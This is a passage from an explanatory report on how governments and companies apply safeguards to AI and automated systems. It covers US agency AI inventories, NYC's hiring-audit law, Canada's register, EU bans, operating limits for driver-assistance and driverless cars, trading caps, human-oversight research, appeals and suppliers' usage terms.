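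In 2024, HHS had four uses that required extra safeguards under the Biden administration's rules, but none of them was on its high-impact list a year later. One was meant to help staff with a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from government care. In its 2024 entry, HHS said that the AI would recommend which reports to prioritise. In the 2025 entry for a very similar tool, it mentioned only extracting information and checking that forms are complete. It is unclear from the inventory whether HHS dropped the ranking or only changed the description. Ranking is a real hazard because a report about a child in danger could wait at the bottom of the list, so the change made children safer only if HHS dropped it.

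### The April 2026 deadline

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their inventories. The table gives some of the results from its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Result |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
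| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, but had not finished an independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
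| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update |

Some agencies had reported no high-impact uses, which can mean that they did not look for any. The Small Business Administration had reported none, and in September 2026 its inspector general reported that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had also left a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans out of its AI inventory. Managers said that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, but the inspector general disagreed. The agency had published its first inventory only in March 2026, and officials could not explain why there were no earlier ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

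DHS published its update in July, three months late. It filled in most of the missing safeguard information for its more than 50 high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes that are hard to interpret:

- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decided that an identity tool for travellers was no longer high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had previously published.
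- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that reads licence plates back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress".
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool had been in use since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.
- The Transportation Security Administration moved a screening tool up to high-impact, the only change in that direction. It listed an appeal process as not applicable.

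DHS also retired three high-impact tools. One detected people in distress in the water. Another was the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate how likely a non-citizen was to abscond. The third screened job applicants' CVs for ICE, which had started using it in January 2026 while pre-deployment testing was still under way.

### Face recognition before an impact assessment

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets immigration agents compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. ICE and CBP began using it in May 2025. In January 2026, the DHS inventory listed it as high-impact, but ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had not yet identified the app's potential impacts. ICE also had not finished its monitoring plans, established a fail-safe or created an appeal process, FedScoop reported.

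M-25-21 allowed ICE to use the app in this condition until the April deadline, so the assessment was not a prerequisite in practice during those months. Agents used Mobile Fortify during a large immigration operation in Minnesota early that year, according to *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), an opinion article critical of the technology. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests, but this figure does not show how many followed a scan.

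If the app gives the wrong name in one scan out of 1,000, agents who scan 50,000 people will get about 50 wrong names, any of which could lead to a wrongful detention. Of the missing safeguards, an impact assessment could have estimated that number in advance, a fail-safe could have required a second form of identification before an arrest, and an appeal process would have given anyone misidentified a way to correct the mistake.

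The July inventory should have shown whether ICE had completed this work, but FedScoop's account of the revision does not make this clear. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give a face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand agencies. M-25-21 does not bind local police, so even a good federal assessment might not cover how their officers would use the app.

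### Retiring systems or relabelling them

The deadline may have led agencies to give up weak systems, or it may have given them a reason to relabel systems. The changes FedScoop identified support both explanations. Agencies retired or pulled back at least eight high-impact uses (four at Veterans Affairs, one at State and three at DHS). They removed at least six others from the full requirements by reclassifying them or calling them pilots (two at Energy, one at the Environmental Protection Agency and three at DHS). Far more uses kept the high-impact label, including the 90 at Veterans Affairs.

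Some systems may have been retired for reasons other than the rule. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE. The rules may also improve a system without ending its use. The department's chief AI officer had earlier found that ICE was not testing the score enough for bias, according to Just Security. Further tests found no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing.

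Relabelling can also be legitimate. Copilot is a general office assistant, so Energy may well be right that it is not a principal basis for important decisions. CBP's change to the traveller identity tool is harder to accept because the agency gave no reason and removed its earlier answers.

An agency could back up such a decision with an experiment, hiding the AI's output from officials in a random sample of cases to see whether their decisions change. If officials shortlist 20% of low-rated job applicants when they can't see the rating but only 4% when they can, the rating has a large effect on who gets shortlisted, however carefully the officials read the applications.

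Evidence from Labor and Veterans Affairs suggests that the duty stopped some weak systems. At HHS and DHS, relabelling is the more convincing explanation for many of the changes, because the definition let officials avoid the safeguards with a one- or two-sentence justification, and sometimes with none.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 places a similar requirement on private employers. They may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless the tool has a yearly independent bias audit, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify the people affected. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

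The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool, though it may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

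For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 employers had published both. Most of the 391 employers had recently hired graduates of Cornell University, so the results may not apply to other parts of the job market.

Some of these employers had no such tool, and others had decided that theirs was outside the law's scope, so the figures do not show that 95% broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.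 An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The study's term for this is "null compliance". The law's scope has much the same weakness as the federal "principal basis" test.

The published audits were also suspiciously favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and never published it. An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to hide it, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to about $550,000 a year and a discrimination case could cost much more.

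New York State's comptroller, its chief auditor, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law until June 2025 and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 had published an audit, so the comparison does not cover companies that had published nothing.

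The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to look for violations that nobody had complained about. These refusals matter because a rejected applicant who does not know about the software is unlikely to complain.

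### Canada's register and its visa assessment

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems on it. The systems belonged to 42 institutions, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86% were for internal use, and 24% of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Entries rarely explained how staff learned to interpret a system's output, and many did not mention that the output could be wrong.

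The researchers studied only descriptions of the systems and did not measure how many had the impact assessment that Canada's directive requires. Many would not need one because they do not contribute to administrative decisions, but an internal tool can still affect the public. For example, one border agency system flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data.

A second study, *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), examined a case where the government had completed and published the assessment. It covered software that sorts temporary visa applications by complexity. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision on every application. The immigration department's answers to the scored questionnaire put the system at Level II, meaning moderate impact. The department rated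 the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

The researchers compared this assessment with discussions among applicants on Reddit. Applicants described refusals with generic reasons and tried to work out what the department wanted. One reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to over 390. Another wanted family to visit before a baby was born. About 5% of roughly 3,200 posts concerned this type of visa. The posters were not a representative sample and could not see whether the software had affected their cases, so the posts do not establish that it caused any delay or refusal.

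They do suggest a hazard that the department should have examined more closely. Suppose the software quickly approves the eligibility of half the applicants, while the rest wait months for an officer. If people from one country are less likely to be in the fast group, they will wait longer on average, even though the software has refused nobody. The published assessment describes bias tests that could help detect this, but repeatedly notes that such materials are not public. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the system and praised its documentation, but focused on the model rather than on how officers made decisions.

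### Research on companies

Companies generally do not have to publish inventories, so most of the evidence about their practices comes from studies of people who work there. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that staff had become more aware of possible harms, that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, and that companies had adopted more guidelines and software tools for it. But many staff still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often did not fit their products.

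This research can explain why staff skip an assessment, but it can't establish how often they do. In the review, 106 studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI products, though the studies it covers came from many research groups.

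Deng and colleagues call for regulation that companies can realistically implement and that puts substance ahead of procedural compliance. Nahar and colleagues saw an example of such procedural compliance in the team that filled in its templates afterwards, for the benefit of clients.

### What inventories cannot show

An inventory can show that an agency claims to have completed an assessment, but not whether the assessment was good. In its December 2024 inventory, DHS gave identical text for every CBP use that affected rights or safety and had no extension of the compliance deadline. These made up a third of all such uses that the department had deployed. DHS wrote that CBP had tested the system, had identified and mitigated the risks, and might have to keep the details secret. Just Security noted that this revealed no real information.

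Inventories also depend on what agencies choose to report. State auditors criticised New York City in 2026 for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Some uses are missing because the rules at the time did not require their disclosure, such as those of the DHS intelligence office.

To judge the quality of the assessments, an independent reviewer has to read them and compare them with test results, system logs and complaints. A random sample can be enough. If inspectors randomly picked 20 of the 90 high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs and found all 20 assessments adequate, they could be 95% confident that no more than 11 of the 90 were inadequate. If they picked 45 and found them all adequate, that maximum would fall to four.

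## Limits on use and the evidence that they reduce harm

Even a complete and honest assessment covers only the use that assessors examined. A sepsis alarm that did well in a trial on adult wards has not been tested on a children's ward, and a driverless car that has driven millions of miles safely on city streets may have driven few on motorways. Limits on use keep a system within the conditions for which there is evidence. Some are laws that forbid a use altogether, and others are instructions in a manual or terms in a contract. How well a limit works depends greatly on whether software enforces it or users have to remember it.

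### Bans on a use

A ban makes it unnecessary to decide how much testing is enough, because no test result can make the use lawful. It suits cases where people object to the purpose itself, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did with the city's welfare model.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned several uses since 2 February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or an assessment of personality. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a face recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two more bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. Cuatrecasas,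 another law firm, explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that these bans cover sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

The word "solely" limits the ban on predicting crime, so police may still use such software to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime. US agencies can similarly avoid their duties by finding that AI is not "a principal basis" for a decision.

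There is little evidence yet on whether Article 5 has reduced harm. Some American cities banned police use of face recognition earlier, with mixed results. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them at least five times, and Austin police at least 13 times. These are small numbers for large police forces, so the bans probably did reduce use, but reporters could count only the searches that left a record.

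### Operating limits

Operating limits define who may use a system, for which tasks, how much and under what conditions. For a car, they include the types of road, the weather and the speed. Engineers call this set of conditions the operational design domain.

#### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed while the driver supervises. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot switched on hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The owner's manual said Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic. But this highway had 34 junctions and private driveways in the five miles around the crash, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

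The software let the driver turn Autopilot on anyway, about ten seconds before the crash. It detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at 69 mph the first warning would have come only after about 25 seconds. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could be used as a contributing factor.

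The NTSB had already recommended such a restriction in 2017, after a similar death in Florida. Tesla did not officially respond to that recommendation. During the investigation of a fatal 2018 crash in California, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to driver assistance systems like Autopilot "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, said it had no plans to check whether carmakers built in such restrictions.

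NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been in use. It set aside about half, for example because data were missing or another driver was at fault. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left a wet or slippery road, a condition outside Tesla's own recommendations.
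- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before impact in 109 of the 211. In 59 of those, it was visible for at least five seconds.

These figures suggest that a written limit, combined with weak checks on attention, did not keep drivers within the intended use. NHTSA also compared Tesla with other makers and found Tesla's controls unusually weak for a system that did so much of the driving. The figures do not show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. That would require a crash rate, and Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags open in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

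In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update with stronger warnings. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that part of the update was opt-in and easy for owners to reverse.

#### Driverless cars in California

California's 2026 rules, set out in the Department of Motor Vehicles' *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles are designed to be "incapable of operating in the autonomous mode outside" the stated domain. According to CDLLife, a trucking news site, the department can also restrict a fleet's size and speed, and where and in what weather it drives.

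From 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three of the company's cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the problem, and the interim remedy is to keep them off freeways.

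The restriction came before anyone was hurt, and the cars could keep operating on other streets. But people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway now have to travel another way, often with a human driver, so it is unclear whether the restriction reduces injuries overall. The incidents also show a weakness in map-based limits, since all the cars were on roads they were allowed to use and the danger was a lane that workers had closed.

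#### A medical device's stated purpose

A medical device's intended use is its equivalent of an operating domain. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with this damage, and photographs from one model of camera. The software rejects photographs that are too poor to analyse, but it does not screen out patients with an earlier diagnosis, so staff have to check for one.

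US law generally lets doctors use a device on patients its stated purpose doesn't cover. The stated purpose mainly restricts what the manufacturer may sell the device for, so a hospital that wants its staff to follow it has to make its own rule.

### Caps and automatic stops

A cap limits how much damage a system can do, even if it has a fault that testing missed. In the United States, the market access rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject duplicate orders and orders whose price or size appears to be a mistake.

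Brokers need limits on the total value of orders as well as on each order. Suppose a faulty program sends 10,000 orders of $5,000 each. A limit of $1 million per order would stop none of them, but a limit of $10 million on the day's total would stop the program after 2,000 orders. Knight Capital lost its $460 million while the rule was in force because it had not connected its company-wide capital limit to any system that could block orders.

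A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 shows how much a cap can prevent. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that splits large orders into small ones, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up window with 711 warnings, which the system allowed after showing only the first 18 lines. British regulators fined the firm about £62 million and found that it had no limit that would have rejected the entire order.

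Since 2018, EU rules on trading algorithms have required firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages their systems send. Firms also need a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders at once, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. They must first run any new algorithm with preset limits, for instance on the number of orders, which is a form of staged release.

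#### Do trading halts calm markets?

Exchanges can also stop everyone from trading. US stock markets pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. These halts are meant to give people time to find out what is happening and correct faulty orders. However, traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which would make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

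The evidence on trading halts is divided. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered sharply within minutes. Trading in the main stock index future paused for five seconds just before its price stabilised, which suggests that even a short pause can stop a rapid fall. In March 2020, a 7% fall in the index triggered a halt on four days, and the index did not go on to fall 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market. But its members had designed or operated the system they were judging, and nobody can observe what would have happened on those days without a halt.

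China had a much worse experience with a rule introduced in January 2016, which paused trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market at 7%. On 7 January, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes of the end of the pause. Because the thresholds were so close, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do it immediately. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in a mathematical model, in which volatility rises sharply as prices approach the threshold, making a halt more likely. Studies of real trades give weaker support. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that the prices of individual shares in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch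 and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses in individual US shares tended to interrupt price trends and helped the market find a price, but that volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards.

Halts therefore seem better at interrupting a runaway process than at calming people. Interruption is often the more valuable effect for an automated system, since the prospect of a halt does not make a program panic. The magnet effect is more likely when many people or programs compete to act before the halt.

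### Human oversight

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, the two with the highest impact. It also requires specific points at which a person can intervene, completed training courses for staff at Level III, and recurring courses at Level IV. Having a human make the final decision protects against errors only if that person notices when the system is wrong.

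#### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them ratings that supposedly came from AI. In the main set of 40 images, the researchers deliberately made 12 of these supposed AI ratings wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other results.

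| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (11 people) | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderate (11) | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| High (5) | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the most experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than an acceptable product's would be. Even so, the large drop in accuracy when the suggestions were wrong is hard to reconcile with the idea that having a doctor sign off makes a faulty tool safe.

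Training may not stop people from relying on wrong AI advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower.

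#### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad tools

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies. Green argues that people generally can't do what the policies require, and the experiments support this. Green also argues that the policies do harm because they sound reassuring. An agency can adopt a tool that would be unacceptable on its own by promising that an official will check it, and the official gets the blame when it fails. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

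Human decision-makers do more than catch errors. An applicant can explain unusual circumstances to an official, and an official can answer for a decision. Poor oversight can also have some value, since the most experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions. These are reasons to keep officials, but they don't justify counting officials as a safeguard when deciding whether to approve a tool if no one knows how many errors they catch. Canada's rule would be stronger if departments had to measure this.

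European regulators have also become more demanding. In September 2025, the EU's data protection supervisor published a report on flawed assumptions about human oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under Dutch guidance, the human assessor should consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, as Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* notes. In the United Kingdom, the data protection provisions headed *Automated individual decision-making* treat a decision as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a company can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having someone click "approve".

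#### When oversight helps

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An overseer is therefore most useful when they have some advantage over the system, such as a nurse's ability to see that a patient looks grey.

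Rare errors are also harder to catch. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search pictures for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. As a system improves, an organisation can therefore rely less on its staff to notice the remaining mistakes. Airports deal with the same problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check.

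A benefits office could do something similar by planting wrong recommendations in copies of old claims. If it plants 60 and its staff catch 45, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The office can use that figure when it estimates the residual risk. It can also have staff record their own view before they see the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that measures of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, though people liked them less. Staff also need enough time for each case, and they need to be able to disagree with the system without penalty.

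### Appeal and reversal

An appeal brings in someone who has a strong reason to look for a mistake and often knows facts that the system lacks. Appeals are especially valuable in benefits, credit and policing. For example, a lender can't identify wrongful refusals from its own records, so it may learn of one only when an applicant complains.

In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of US public health insurance for older people, appeals correct many wrong refusals but may leave more uncorrected. According to the health policy organisation KFF, insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, correcting about 306,000 decisions. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the other 2.8 million refusals were likely right more often. But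 if only a fifth of those were wrong, about 565,000 errors remained, far more than the appeals corrected. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

People also need to be able to appeal before a penalty takes effect. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to decide automatically whether unemployment claimants had committed fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fraud findings and reversed 93% of them. By then it had taken money from people's wages and tax refunds, and many had never seen the notice telling them they could object. Delaying penalties until the appeal deadline had passed would have prevented much of this harm.

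In policing, an appeal usually comes too late to prevent the harm. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false face recognition match and held him for about 30 hours. Under a 2024 settlement, the city's police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone. They must first have independent evidence, and this requirement can prevent wrongful arrests.

People can contest a decision effectively only if they know the reason for it. US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions (Homo Digitalis, 2025). In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Applicants can then challenge the score, even if a bank employee formally refused the loan.

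### Retesting after changes

A limit on changes keeps the system in use close to the one that passed the test. For medical devices, the update plans that the FDA can approve in advance, called predetermined change control plans, have three parts:

1. a description of each planned change
2. the method for developing and testing it, including the results it must achieve
3. an assessment of its benefits and risks

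The maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it every six months. The plan could require each new version to catch at least 60% of cases in each of three age groups when tested on records not used for training. If a new version caught only 52% of cases among patients over 80, hospitals would keep the old one. A version for children would fall outside the plan and need its own application. There is little evidence yet on whether devices with such plans fail less often than others.

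Canada's directive has a less precise rule. According to the Government of Canada, a department needs an updated impact assessment if it upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies it to different clients or uses it for another service. Retraining does not require an update if it has no significant effect on how the system works. Since retraining can change any of a model's answers, the department can only find out whether the effect is significant by testing the new version.

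California requires a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change to a driverless service, including changes to its level of automation or days of operation, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. For ordinary cars, the company must update its safety case and complete at least 25,000 more miles of testing. That is too few miles to show much about crash rates, since human drivers have a reported crash only about once every 530,000 miles, on RAND's figures. By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above one per 8,300 miles, which is more than 60 times the human rate. The testing may reveal frequent problems, such as cars stopping in the wrong place, but most of the evidence about rare problems has to come from the safety case.

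Systems also need retesting after they are repaired. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine Waymo's software fix for cars that had passed stopped school buses. CBT News, a site for car dealers, reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the fix.

### Suppliers' terms

An organisation that builds on another company's AI model also has to follow that company's rules. The main suppliers have similar policies for high-risk uses:

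| Supplier and date of policy | Requirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Human review of high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment, medicine, migration and law enforcement |
| Google, December 2024 | Human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm a person's rights, for example in employment, finance or health care |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Review by a qualified professional before legal, medical, financial and similar advice reaches consumers, who must also be told that AI was involved |

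Suppliers can scan requests automatically and suspend accounts that break the rules. This can work against someone who asks for malicious software, because the purpose is clear from the request. It is poorly suited to enforcing rules on human review, because a supplier can see that a bank sent a loan application and received a recommendation, but not whether a loan officer read the file. If the bank downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the supplier can't even see the request. Suppliers' policies also rely on human review without requiring evidence that it works, so Green's criticism applies to them.

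A supplier may also lack the power to insist on its terms. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the department. It said it had kept similar limits, partly by supplying its models only through the cloud, where its safety systems would operate.

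Anthropic sued, and on 27 August a federal judge in California ruled against the government's measures and called the supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a supply chain risk label in a separate and narrower case, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

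The department held that the law and the government, not a private company, should decide how the military uses AI. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because, it argued, current models were not reliable enough for that use. A supplier may well know more than its customer about where a model fails. But a customer that disagrees can look for a supplier with looser terms, so contractual limits are a weak way to protect people who are not party to the contract.
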